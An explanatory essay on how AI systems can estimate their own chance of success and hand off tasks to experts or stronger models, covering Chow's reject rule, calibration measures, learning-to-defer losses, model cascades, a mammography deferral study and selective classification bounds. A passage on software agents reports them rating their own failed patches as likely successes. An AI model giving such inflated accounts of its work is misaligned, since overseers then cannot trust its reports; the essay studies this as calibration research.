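# Knowing when to defer: can AI systems tell which tasks are beyond them?

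## What must a system know to hand off the right tasks?

Handing off a task means passing it to another person, tool or model instead of doing it oneself. This matters for AI because the same system can do well on one kind of task and badly on another that looks no harder to a person. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. If such a system kept the tasks it does well and handed off the others, its weaknesses would matter little beyond the cost of the help. But something has to choose which tasks to hand off, and often only the system itself can do so. Engineers worked on this choice as early as the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters. Much of the recent work concerns language models.

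A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file editor or a command line, that works through a task in many steps, using the result of each step in the next. Developers commonly change a model after its initial training in two ways. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

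### Abstaining, deferring and delegating

A system abstains, or rejects, when it declines to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the task. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to release each answer. Its examples of useful applications include medical diagnosis, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm and a human expert could take the doubtful cases.

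To decide whether to defer to a particular expert, such as a radiologist or a larger model, a system must estimate both its own chance of being right and the expert's. Delegating usually means that an agent gives all or part of a task to another model or tool and continues with the result. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier language models on tasks in a computer terminal, treats escalation to a stronger model as a resource for an agent to allocate, like extra turns or extra thinking effort. To allocate any of these sensibly, an agent needs some estimate of its chance of success.

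That estimate is the common element. It can be a single number for each task, as long as the number tracks actual outcomes, and it does not require rich self-knowledge.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two conditions under which a system's confidence score should be low. In ambiguity rejection, the system was trained on many similar cases but cannot get the answer from them, perhaps because the inputs omit something important or the model is too simple for the pattern. More data of the same sort may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data. Novel cases become common under distribution shift, which is any difference between the tasks a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on.

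### Before the attempt and after it

Before a system attempts a task, it can estimate the probability that it will succeed (in-advance confidence), and after it produces an answer, it can estimate the probability that the answer is right (after-the-fact confidence). Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that most research on language models has dealt with after-the-fact confidence, although a system needs in-advance confidence when the attempt itself is expensive or a failure does damage.

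The two are harder to separate in an experiment than in theory. Some recent models, known as reasoning models, produce long hidden working before they reply. Asked how likely it is to solve a short programming problem, such a model may solve it in the hidden working and then report on the result. Barkan and colleagues therefore allowed no hidden working when they measured in-advance confidence on short tasks.

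The two kinds of estimate also suit different designs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated" rejector that filters cases before they reach the predictor, so the predictor doesn't have to run on rejected cases. Because this rejector can't use the predictor's output, it mostly catches novel cases. A "dependent" rejector runs after the predictor and can use its output, so it can also catch ambiguous cases.

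A later estimate of success is not necessarily better than an earlier one, even though it rests on more information. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents estimate the chance of success on software tasks at several stages. For one change to a web browser, an agent estimated a 45% chance before any work began, noting that the right internal name for a setting would be hard to find without a reference. A second agent, built on the same model, read the finished patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. A single case proves little, but this one shows how a plausible-looking answer can raise confidence without being evidence of success.

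### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that a system attaches a probability to every task. There are two separate things to ask of these numbers.

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. The crudest check is overconfidence, the amount by which the average predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. In *Blind Spots*, overconfidence on one set of terminal tasks was 13 percentage points for the model GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a finer measure that groups tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

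Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success got higher confidence than every failure.

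The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks, and each will solve five. System A estimates a 50% chance of success on every task. System B estimates 95% on each of the five it will solve and 85% on each of the five it will fail.

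| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 50% | 90% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 40 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

B is better for handing off tasks, although A looks better on every measure except the last. A's estimates are accurate overall, since half of the tasks it rates at 50% succeed, while B gives 85% to tasks that it always fails. But if B keeps only the tasks it rates above 90%, it keeps exactly the five it will solve and hands off the rest. Its coverage, the share of tasks that a system keeps, is then 50%, with no errors. A gives all ten tasks the same number, so any threshold makes it either keep them all or hand them all off.

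So adjusting the numbers can fix B's fault but not A's. The adjustment works only if someone has checked enough of B's past results to learn that 85% means failure, and if that stays true for the next batch of tasks.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a real system that resembles System A. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acted as an agent in a simulated household and was set to always choose its most probable output. Before its first step on each of 64 probe tasks, it gave a confidence of exactly 0.50. Unlike System A, it was not well calibrated, because untrained agents of this type finished only about 20% of their episodes.

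Kaddour and colleagues describe a case where the cure for B worked but did not help much. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches for 100 software tasks and put the average chance of success at 73%, when the true rate was 35%. Their AUROC was 0.58, barely above chance. Telling the agents to hunt for bugs before giving a number lowered their confidence almost equally on good patches (0.11) and bad ones (0.12), and did not improve sorting. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success, did far more for calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But it rescales the estimates without reordering them. Calibrated estimates that sort this badly must mostly lie near 35%, so the correction turned an overconfident reviewer into something close to System A.

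A and B also show that a task's "probability of success" depends on the information used to estimate it. The right estimate for every task is 50% if all that is known is that half of them succeed. With a sign that separates the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail, the right estimates become 100% and 0%. Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps in choosing which tasks to hand off.

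### Chow's threshold

The rule that turns such a probability into a decision dates from 1957. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, C. K. Chow considered a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some errors unavoidable, so Chow let the machine reject a character and hand it off to a second scan or a human inspector. Denis, Hebiri and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments*, credit this paper with introducing the reject option into classification. Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives the rule in its simplest form.

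The derivation takes a few lines. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and declining cost c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. The expected cost of answering is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

Declining costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. It is therefore the cheaper choice when c is less than 1 − p, that is, when

p < 1 − c.

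With c = 0.1, the system should decline whenever its chance of being right, p, is below 0.9. At p = 0.95, answering carries an average penalty of 0.05, less than the 0.1 for declining. At p = 0.85, the average penalty for answering is 0.15, so declining is better. For a hundred tasks at p = 0.85, the total penalty would be about 15 for answering and 10 for declining, even though the system would have got about 85 of them right. Chow acknowledged that rejection discards some answers that would have been correct, and that this tradeoff gets worse as the error rate falls.

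When costs are on another scale, Chow's general threshold replaces c with a ratio. The ratio is how much more declining costs than a right answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a right answer. If an error costs $50, a manual check $2 and a right answer nothing, the ratio is 0.04, and the machine should reject a case when its answer is less than 96% likely to be right. Chow proved that no rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections.

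The formula leaves out the effort of attempting a task, which is negligible for a character reader. An agent, however, may spend an hour on a task before it fails. If the attempt adds a loss of a, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p + a, and an agent deciding in advance should decline when p < 1 − c + a. With c = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the minimum p for attempting the task rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

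Under the basic rule, the bar is 0.9 when c = 0.1. A declines all ten tasks, for a total loss of 1. B's two numbers happen to fall on either side of the bar, so it keeps the right five tasks and its loss is 0.5. When c = 0.3, the bar drops to 0.7, and both of B's numbers are above it. B keeps all ten tasks and fails five, for a loss of 5, while A again declines everything, for a loss of 3. With the corrected threshold, B's loss would be 1.5. A badly calibrated system that sorts perfectly can therefore do worse than one that cannot sort at all if its numbers are taken at face value.

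The rule assumes that p is known. In the 1957 paper, Chow took the statistics of the printing noise as given. The 1970 paper concedes that in most recognition tasks the designer does not fully know the underlying distributions, and it suggests testing the designer's assumptions by comparing the theoretical trade-off between errors and rejections with the one observed in practice. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) goes further and calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says the estimate is especially hard to make with deep neural networks, which include language models.

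*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision to hand off a task depends only on whether the system's probability of success is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A system can therefore hand off the right tasks if it estimates its chances precisely near the threshold. Its estimates can be fairly rough elsewhere, as long as they aren't badly wrong.

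Errors that differ from one kind of task to another are more troublesome. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of data. The same problem can arise when a system estimates its own abilities. Suppose an assistant gives itself a 70% chance of success on each task in two equally large batches, one of programming tasks and one of legal tasks. It then succeeds on 95% of the programming tasks and 45% of the legal ones. Over both batches together it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the tasks succeed. With c = 0.4, the threshold for keeping a task is 0.6, so the assistant keeps them all, including the legal tasks, more than half of which it fails.

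Separate thresholds for programming and law would fix this if someone had already sorted the tasks into those categories and counted the failures in each. Nobody can do that for every kind of task a general-purpose system might meet. The worst cases are blind spots, kinds of task on which a system is confident it will succeed but fails. Its confidence estimates come from the same training as the abilities they are supposed to measure. Can a system with uneven abilities estimate its chance of success on each task well enough, even where it is weak?

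## How does a system learn that someone else would do better?

A system that estimates its own chance of success perfectly can still hand off the wrong tasks, because the right choice also depends on how well the other party would do them. Chow's rule represents the other party with a single penalty for declining, the same for every case. That is reasonable when the other party is an inspector who can read almost any smudged numeral, but less so when it is a doctor, a judge or another model that handles some cases worse than others.

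Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a system that defers whenever its confidence is low ignores how well the expert would do. They proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to choose between its own answer and a particular expert's, using data on that expert's performance. In one of their examples, a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on confidence would pass these to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should answer. Similarly, if a judge is very inaccurate about one group of defendants, a program that advises the judge may do better to keep cases from that group that it would otherwise pass on.

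### Comparing two chances of being right

Let p be, as before, the system's chance of being right on an input, and let q be the expert's chance on the same input. The error rate of the system and the expert together is

L = E[ (1 − r) · 1(h ≠ y) + r · 1(m ≠ y) ].

Here y is the right answer, h the system's answer and m the expert's. The rejector's decision r is 1 if the task goes to the expert and 0 if the system keeps it. 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all tasks. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that L is lowest when the system's own answer is always the most probable label and the system defers whenever q is at least as large as p.

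Two tasks are enough to show how this differs from a confidence threshold.

| | System's chance (p) | Expert's chance (q) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60% | 50% | keep |
| Task 2 | 80% | 95% | hand off |

Expected errors are lowest, at 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, when the system keeps the task it is 60% confident about and hands off the one it is 80% confident about. A confidence threshold between 60% and 80% does the reverse, giving 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. A lower threshold keeps both tasks (0.60), and a higher one hands off both (0.55). Even with perfectly calibrated confidence, no threshold reaches 0.45.

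If consulting the expert carries a fee f, on a scale where an error counts as a loss of 1, the system should defer when q − f is larger than p. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − q + f, except that c varies from input to input. Madras and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training, that learning to defer reduces to learning to reject when the expert's loss is the same on every input.

The expert may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's history. The system can still estimate q, the probability that the expert is right, from a record of how often the expert was right on similar inputs. But that estimate averages over the information the system lacks. If the expert is excellent on half of a group of cases and hopeless on the other half, and nothing in the input separates the halves, the system can only give them all the same q.

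One obvious way to apply the rule is to train a classifier (a program that assigns each input one of several labels), train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this leads to the right decisions if the models are flexible enough, but show how it can fail when the models aren't. In their example, the larger of two groups of data needs a complicated boundary between its labels, which the expert handles perfectly, while a straight line is enough for the smaller group. A classifier that can only draw straight lines compromises between the groups when it is trained alone on all the data, and probably fits neither. It can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert if it is trained together with the rejector.

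### Treating "defer" as one more label

Training the two together by minimising L directly is not practical. Neural networks learn through small adjustments. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved slightly, then moves them in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for L because L counts errors, and a slight adjustment usually changes no decision. L therefore stays the same until an adjustment flips a decision, and then it jumps.

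Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for L. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises L. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer with more than two labels, and it needs only one extra output on an ordinary classifier. The network gives a score to every label and to a further option, "defer". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Write s_y for the share of the right label and s_d for the share of "defer". The loss on one training example is

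−log s_y − 1(m = y) · log s_d.

The first term rewards a large share for the right label. The second rewards a large share for deferring, but only when the expert answered this example correctly. When the expert was wrong, only the first term applies, and any share that goes to "defer" leaves less for the right label.

To see why this leads to the right comparison, take many examples with the same input. Label k is right in a fraction P(k) of them, and the expert is right in a fraction q. The average loss is then

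−Σ P(k) log s_k − q log s_d.

A sum of this form is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights, P(k) and q. The weights add up to 1 + q, so the best share is P(k)/(1 + q) for label k and q/(1 + q) for "defer". Because the denominators are equal, "defer" gets the largest share exactly when q exceeds the probability of the most likely label. For Task 1 above, the most likely label gets 0.60/1.50 = 0.40 and "defer" gets 0.50/1.50 = 0.33, so the system keeps the task. For Task 2, the shares are 0.41 and 0.49, so it defers.

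A system can make the right decision about deferring even when the probability behind it is impossible. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed that when the softmax gives "defer" a share of s_d, the implied chance that the expert is right is s_d/(1 − s_d). A perfect expert should produce a share of exactly one half, but the softmax allows higher shares, which imply a chance above 100%. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The implied chance was above 100% on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. After they capped those values at 100%, the expected calibration error was still 7.58%.

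Their remedy replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no predictions. There is one for each label (is this the right one?) and one for the expert (will the expert be right?). With φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) and g for the raw scores, the one-versus-all loss is

φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_k) over the wrong labels k + φ(g_d) if the expert was right, or φ(−g_d) if not.

The first two parts push up the score of the right label and push down the others. The last part trains the "defer" score only on the expert's record, so 1/(1 + e^(−g_d)) directly estimates q and always lies between 0 and 1. The system still defers when g_d is at least as high as every label's score, and the loss remains consistent. Calibration error in the same experiment fell to 3.01%, and accuracy was comparable or better on tasks that included hate speech, galaxy types and skin lesions. However, the label probabilities no longer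 add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that the method may perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

The better estimate of q matters most when circumstances change after training. If the expert's fee doubles, a system with sound estimates of p and q can apply the new fee immediately, while one that has learned only whether to defer on each task would need retraining.

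### When the classifier cannot learn everything

Consistency assumes that training can choose any function, but real training chooses from a restricted class, such as networks of a certain size. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, constructed a case where this matters. The expert is perfect in one region, and outside it a straight line separates the two labels. A perfect solution needs just two straight lines, one to mark off the expert's region and one to separate the labels. The earlier methods, including the 2020 surrogate and the one-versus-all loss, did not get near zero error even with more training data.

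The 2020 loss shows why. Suppose that the expert answered a training example correctly and the network gives "defer" a share of 0.90 and the right label 0.05. Handing off this task is the right decision, but the loss is 3.10 (with natural logarithms), nearly all of it from the small share for the label. The lowest value the loss can take on such an example is 1.39, when the two options split the total evenly. So tasks that the classifier will never handle still pull its boundary away from where the remaining tasks need it. Mozannar and colleagues put the two shares inside one logarithm instead:

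−2 log( s_y + 1(m = y) · s_d ).

The same example now has a loss of 0.10. If the expert was right, the network can keep this loss low by giving the right label, by deferring, or by any mixture of the two. They proved that minimising the new loss finds a perfect solution whenever the restricted class contains one, provided the class allows its scores to be scaled freely.

On noisy synthetic data, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the new loss gave an error of 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method, the 2020 surrogate. An exact solver reached 11.2%, but it can't handle large data sets. On real data sets of images, text and tables, the new loss was only competitive with the best earlier method for each. The constructed cases probably overstate how much this failure matters in practice. A classifier that specialises may also be very poor at the tasks it hands off, which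 becomes a problem if the expert is unavailable.

Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss is also consistent in the original sense, which covers cases where no perfect solution exists. Together with Anqi Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They start by rewriting the true loss. Let c be the cost of deferring on a particular task, for instance 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, and count "defer" as one of the possible answers. The true loss is then

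c · 1(answer ≠ y) + (1 − c) · 1(answer ≠ y and answer ≠ defer).

It is easy to check. The right label makes both terms zero, a wrong label gives c + (1 − c) = 1, and deferring gives c. Replacing each of the two indicators with a smooth decreasing function Ψ produces a whole family of surrogates:

c · Ψ(s_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(s_y + s_d).

If Ψ(t) is −log t, this is the 2023 loss apart from the factor of 2. If Ψ(t) is 1 − t, the surrogate has both kinds of consistency for any cost c between 0 and 1, so c can include a fee as well as the expert's errors. Roughly speaking, it also has a bound on how far the true loss can be from the best in the restricted class when the surrogate is close to its own best.

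These proofs establish what to minimise, but training may still fail to minimise it. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, even when two straight lines would solve a problem perfectly, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most theorists believe. In the team's own tests with straight lines, ordinary training reached zero error on the training data. The proof concerns the worst case, and real problems may be easier.

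### Several experts, fixed models and cascades

With several experts, each one becomes an extra label with its own cost, and the best choice is the option with the lowest expected cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantees to this setting. With one expert, Ψ(t) = −log t is enough to find a perfect solution when one exists. Their proof for two or more experts does not cover this function, but it does cover 1 − t.

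In two-stage training, the classifier already exists and stays fixed. It counts as one of the experts, and only the router, which assigns tasks, learns. The fixed classifier can't specialise in what the other experts do badly, so this approach loses some of the benefit of training the classifier and router together. But it works with models that users can't alter, as is usually the case with language models rented from a company.

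A cascade of language models is a simple case. A small, cheap model receives every query and passes some to a larger, more expensive one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for a call to the large model.

| | Small model right | Large model right | Cost of keeping | Cost of passing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 70% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Query B | 88% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
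| Query C | 20% | 22% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Only query A is worth passing to the larger model. A cascade that uses only the small model's confidence would pass C on first, even though the larger model's answer is almost as likely to be wrong. Query C needs a third option, such as asking a person or admitting that neither model can answer.

In the two-stage theory, the router picks a model before any model has answered. In a cascade, the small model has already run, so the resources it used no longer matter when deciding whether to defer, and its answer is extra evidence for that decision.

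The theory doesn't quite fit language models, because the proofs about labels assume a fixed list of possible answers and most queries have no such list. Two-stage training largely avoids this problem because the router's only labels are the models themselves, and training it requires only a score for each model's answer to past queries. Someone still has to grade those answers, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for legal advice.

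A system that hands off a task may also have to decide what to send with it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and a source of advice, such as a document search, before seeing the advice. These systems are penalized for errors and for using each expert or source. The best policy finds the advice option with the lowest expected total penalty for each expert, including the option of no advice, and then picks the expert with the lowest total. An expert who is worse unaided can be the best choice if the advice helps enough to outweigh the penalty for using it.

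The natural way to train such a system is to multiply a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice, but this can teach it to pick the wrong expert. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. Expert 1 without advice is the best choice. With one common type of loss, though, the product ends up comparing 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for expert 1 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for expert 2, and training settles on expert 2. This happens because expert 1's figure includes the high cost of using it with advice, which no sensible policy would do.

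Montreuil and colleagues' own method uses one unaided expert as a reference. Suppose an option fails on 10% of the tasks that the reference gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time. The option's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The reference's result is available for every training task, so even tasks for which nobody bought the advice improve the estimate of this error rate. On two data sets, including the fact-checking collection FEVER, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tried. These results come from development data that the researchers also used to pick the reference, so the test is not fully independent.

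### A trial run on screening records

The most detailed evaluation of deferral comes from medicine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a two-stage deferral system from Google and DeepMind. Regulation and commercial secrecy often prevent changes to diagnostic models, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score for each scan. It estimates from past cases with a known diagnosis how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they did better.

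The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
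| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC deferred to the full two-reader process in both settings. In the first, specificity fell by one percentage point, which counted as no worse under the study's five-point margin. In the second, CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

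The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved specificity for three systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but gave no improvement for the two strongest. To find out whether better training would have helped, they trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even then the two strongest systems hardly improved. Their confidence scores did not separate out the cases where a radiologist would have done better, so no rule based on the score could find them. A rejector that also used the X-ray might have found some, but the study did not try one.

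One result was encouraging for systems with uneven abilities. The breast cancer model had markedly lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC had no access to age, yet it deferred more often for these women. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though CoDoC still did not do better than the reader in that group.

All of this work used old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as "hypothetical". Later evidence from real screening comes from somewhat different designs. A Swedish randomised trial of 80,033 women, summarised in the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. AI support also reduced reading work by 44.3%. The trial tested AI-aided reading and involved no learned comparison between the AI and the readers.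 Simulated triage schemes are often simpler still. In one listed in the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, low-scoring scans pass as normal and higher-scoring ones go to two readers. Its designers set the cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all examinations, so it fixes the workload but does not depend on who is more likely to be right.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

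The radiologists whose readings are in CoDoC's records did not know that a machine would select cases for them. In actual use, the deferral itself is a hint that a scan is doubtful. Readers might look longer or suspect cancer more readily, and they would see fewer easy scans each day. The old readings were also not all independent, because the second reader in Britain could see the first reader's opinion.

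Supporters of deferral can reply that the alternative, showing people an AI's second opinion, can also lead to errors. Mozannar and colleagues cite studies in which people relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong, and Verma and Nalisnick cite one in which AI misled doctors who had been confident of their diagnosis. Under deferral, a person can answer without seeing the machine's answer. This is a good reason to prefer deferral to second opinions, but it doesn't show that readers are as accurate on deferred cases as they were in the records. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective trials and further reader studies are still necessary.

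Experts also change. Doctors gain experience, hospitals replace staff, and companies update their models. If the expert on Task 2 drops from 95% to 70%, a system that keeps handing off those tasks makes 30 errors per hundred, when it would have made 20 by answering them itself. The evidence is fairly reassuring for modest changes. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with British readers whose decisions weren't used to train it, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader. Two-stage systems have a further advantage, because a new expert requires only a new router. A classifier trained jointly with the old expert may be poor at whole groups of tasks that the new expert can't do either.

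The need for records is harder to avoid, because training requires both the expert's answer and the right answer for the same tasks. The right answer must often come from a more reliable source than the expert, such as a biopsy or a panel of radiologists. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the answers of many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Simple rejectors also need less data. In one American test, CoDoC trained on data with only 26 cancers and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with no loss of sensitivity, although the test set contained only about 30 cancers.

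Screening is one narrow task repeated thousands of times, but a general-purpose assistant would need records for every kind of task on which it or its experts might be weak, and rare kinds would have few or none. Normal use adds records of the expert's performance only on tasks the system hands off, so it doesn't show how the expert would have done on the tasks the system kept, including those it should have handed off.

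## Can any system be guaranteed to notice what it does not know?

Records of past tasks can't include every kind of task a system is weak at, but they can support a guarantee about the tasks it keeps rather than defers. Research on such guarantees is called selective classification. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a trade-off between coverage, the share of tasks the system keeps, and risk, its error rate on those tasks. A system that keeps fewer tasks can usually achieve a lower error rate on them, and the theory concerns how low that rate can go at each level of coverage.

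### A bound on the error rate

Chow's rule needs a price for errors and a price for declining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such prices are hard to set for, say, an autopilot that hands control back to a driver. Their method starts instead from the highest error rate that the user will accept. It takes a trained classifier, any score of the classifier's confidence, and a set of graded examples that played no part in training. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the n examples that score above it, and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If k of the n answers were wrong, the bound b solves

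Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of n. The left side is the probability of k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b, so δ is the chance that a lucky sample makes the system look better than it is. If b is below the user's target, the method lowers the threshold to keep more tasks; otherwise, it raises it.

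Each threshold the method tries is another chance for a lucky result, so it divides the permitted chance of being misled among the tries. With 1,000 graded examples it makes ten tries, so an overall chance of 5% allows 0.5% for each. If one threshold keeps 400 examples and all 400 answers are right, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^400 = 0.005, which gives b = 1.3%. The developer can then be 95% confident that the system will get at most 1.3% of the tasks above that threshold wrong.

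Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on standard collections of photographs, with δ set at 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, using a network that was right about 93.5% of the time, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while keeping 79% of the images. On the harder CIFAR-100, they could keep only 21% of the images with a guarantee of at most 2%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes another option, in which the user fixes the coverage and looks for the lowest error rate. That would suit a clinic whose specialists can see only a certain number of referrals.

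The proof assumes nothing about the confidence score, so the bound is valid even when the score is poor, but it may be far from the target. System A in the first section, which gave every task the same confidence and failed half of them, would get a bound of a little over 50% and could not lower it.

The proof assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the graded examples. Ambiguous cases appear among the graded examples about as often as they do in use, so the bound accounts for their errors. But novel cases may be missing from the graded examples altogether. Hendrickx and colleagues trace novelty to causes such as broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the system and changes in the data over time. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss the signs of COVID-19. An error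 bound computed on those scans could be correct for similar scans but useless for the new disease.

### What an average leaves out

Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers only average accuracy across tasks. Suppose a system keeps 10,000 tasks. It gets 94.8% of the 9,500 common ones right, but the other 500 are all of one rare kind, and it gets them all wrong. Overall it is right on 9,006 tasks, or 90.06%, so it meets a guarantee of 90%. If it is as confident on the rare tasks as on the others, raising the confidence threshold won't single them out. A stricter target of 99% would at least reveal that something was wrong, because the rare tasks alone produce a 5% error rate. But the system could still meet that target while failing every task of a kind that made up only 0.5% of the total.

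*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how far the guarantees of conformal prediction can extend beyond the average. This method attaches a range to a numerical prediction, such as a fall in blood pressure of 10–15 mmHg after a drug. In its simplest form, it fits a model on half of the past cases and measures the model's errors on the other half. It then makes the range wide enough to have contained the true value in, say, 95% of that second half. For new patients from the same population, the range is right at least 95% of the time on average, whatever that population looks like. But it could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it is right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

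Ideally, the range given for each individual patient would have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that when the inputs vary continuously and the developer makes no assumptions about the population, any method that guarantees this must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, that the range be right for 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to satisfy it is to make the range wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if every failure falls in one group with a tenth of the patients, the failure rate in that group is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. In general, keeping failures below α × δ overall keeps them below α in every group with a share of at least δ. This method makes the ranges very wide, but their main theorem is that no method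 can do essentially better without further assumptions.

The reason is roughly that no two patients are exactly alike. Whichever cases the developer has checked, some group making up a tenth of the population includes none of them. Without an assumption about how similar patients' outcomes are related, the checked cases give no information about that group. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimating the average or median outcome for a given input, so the difficulty isn't limited to ranges.

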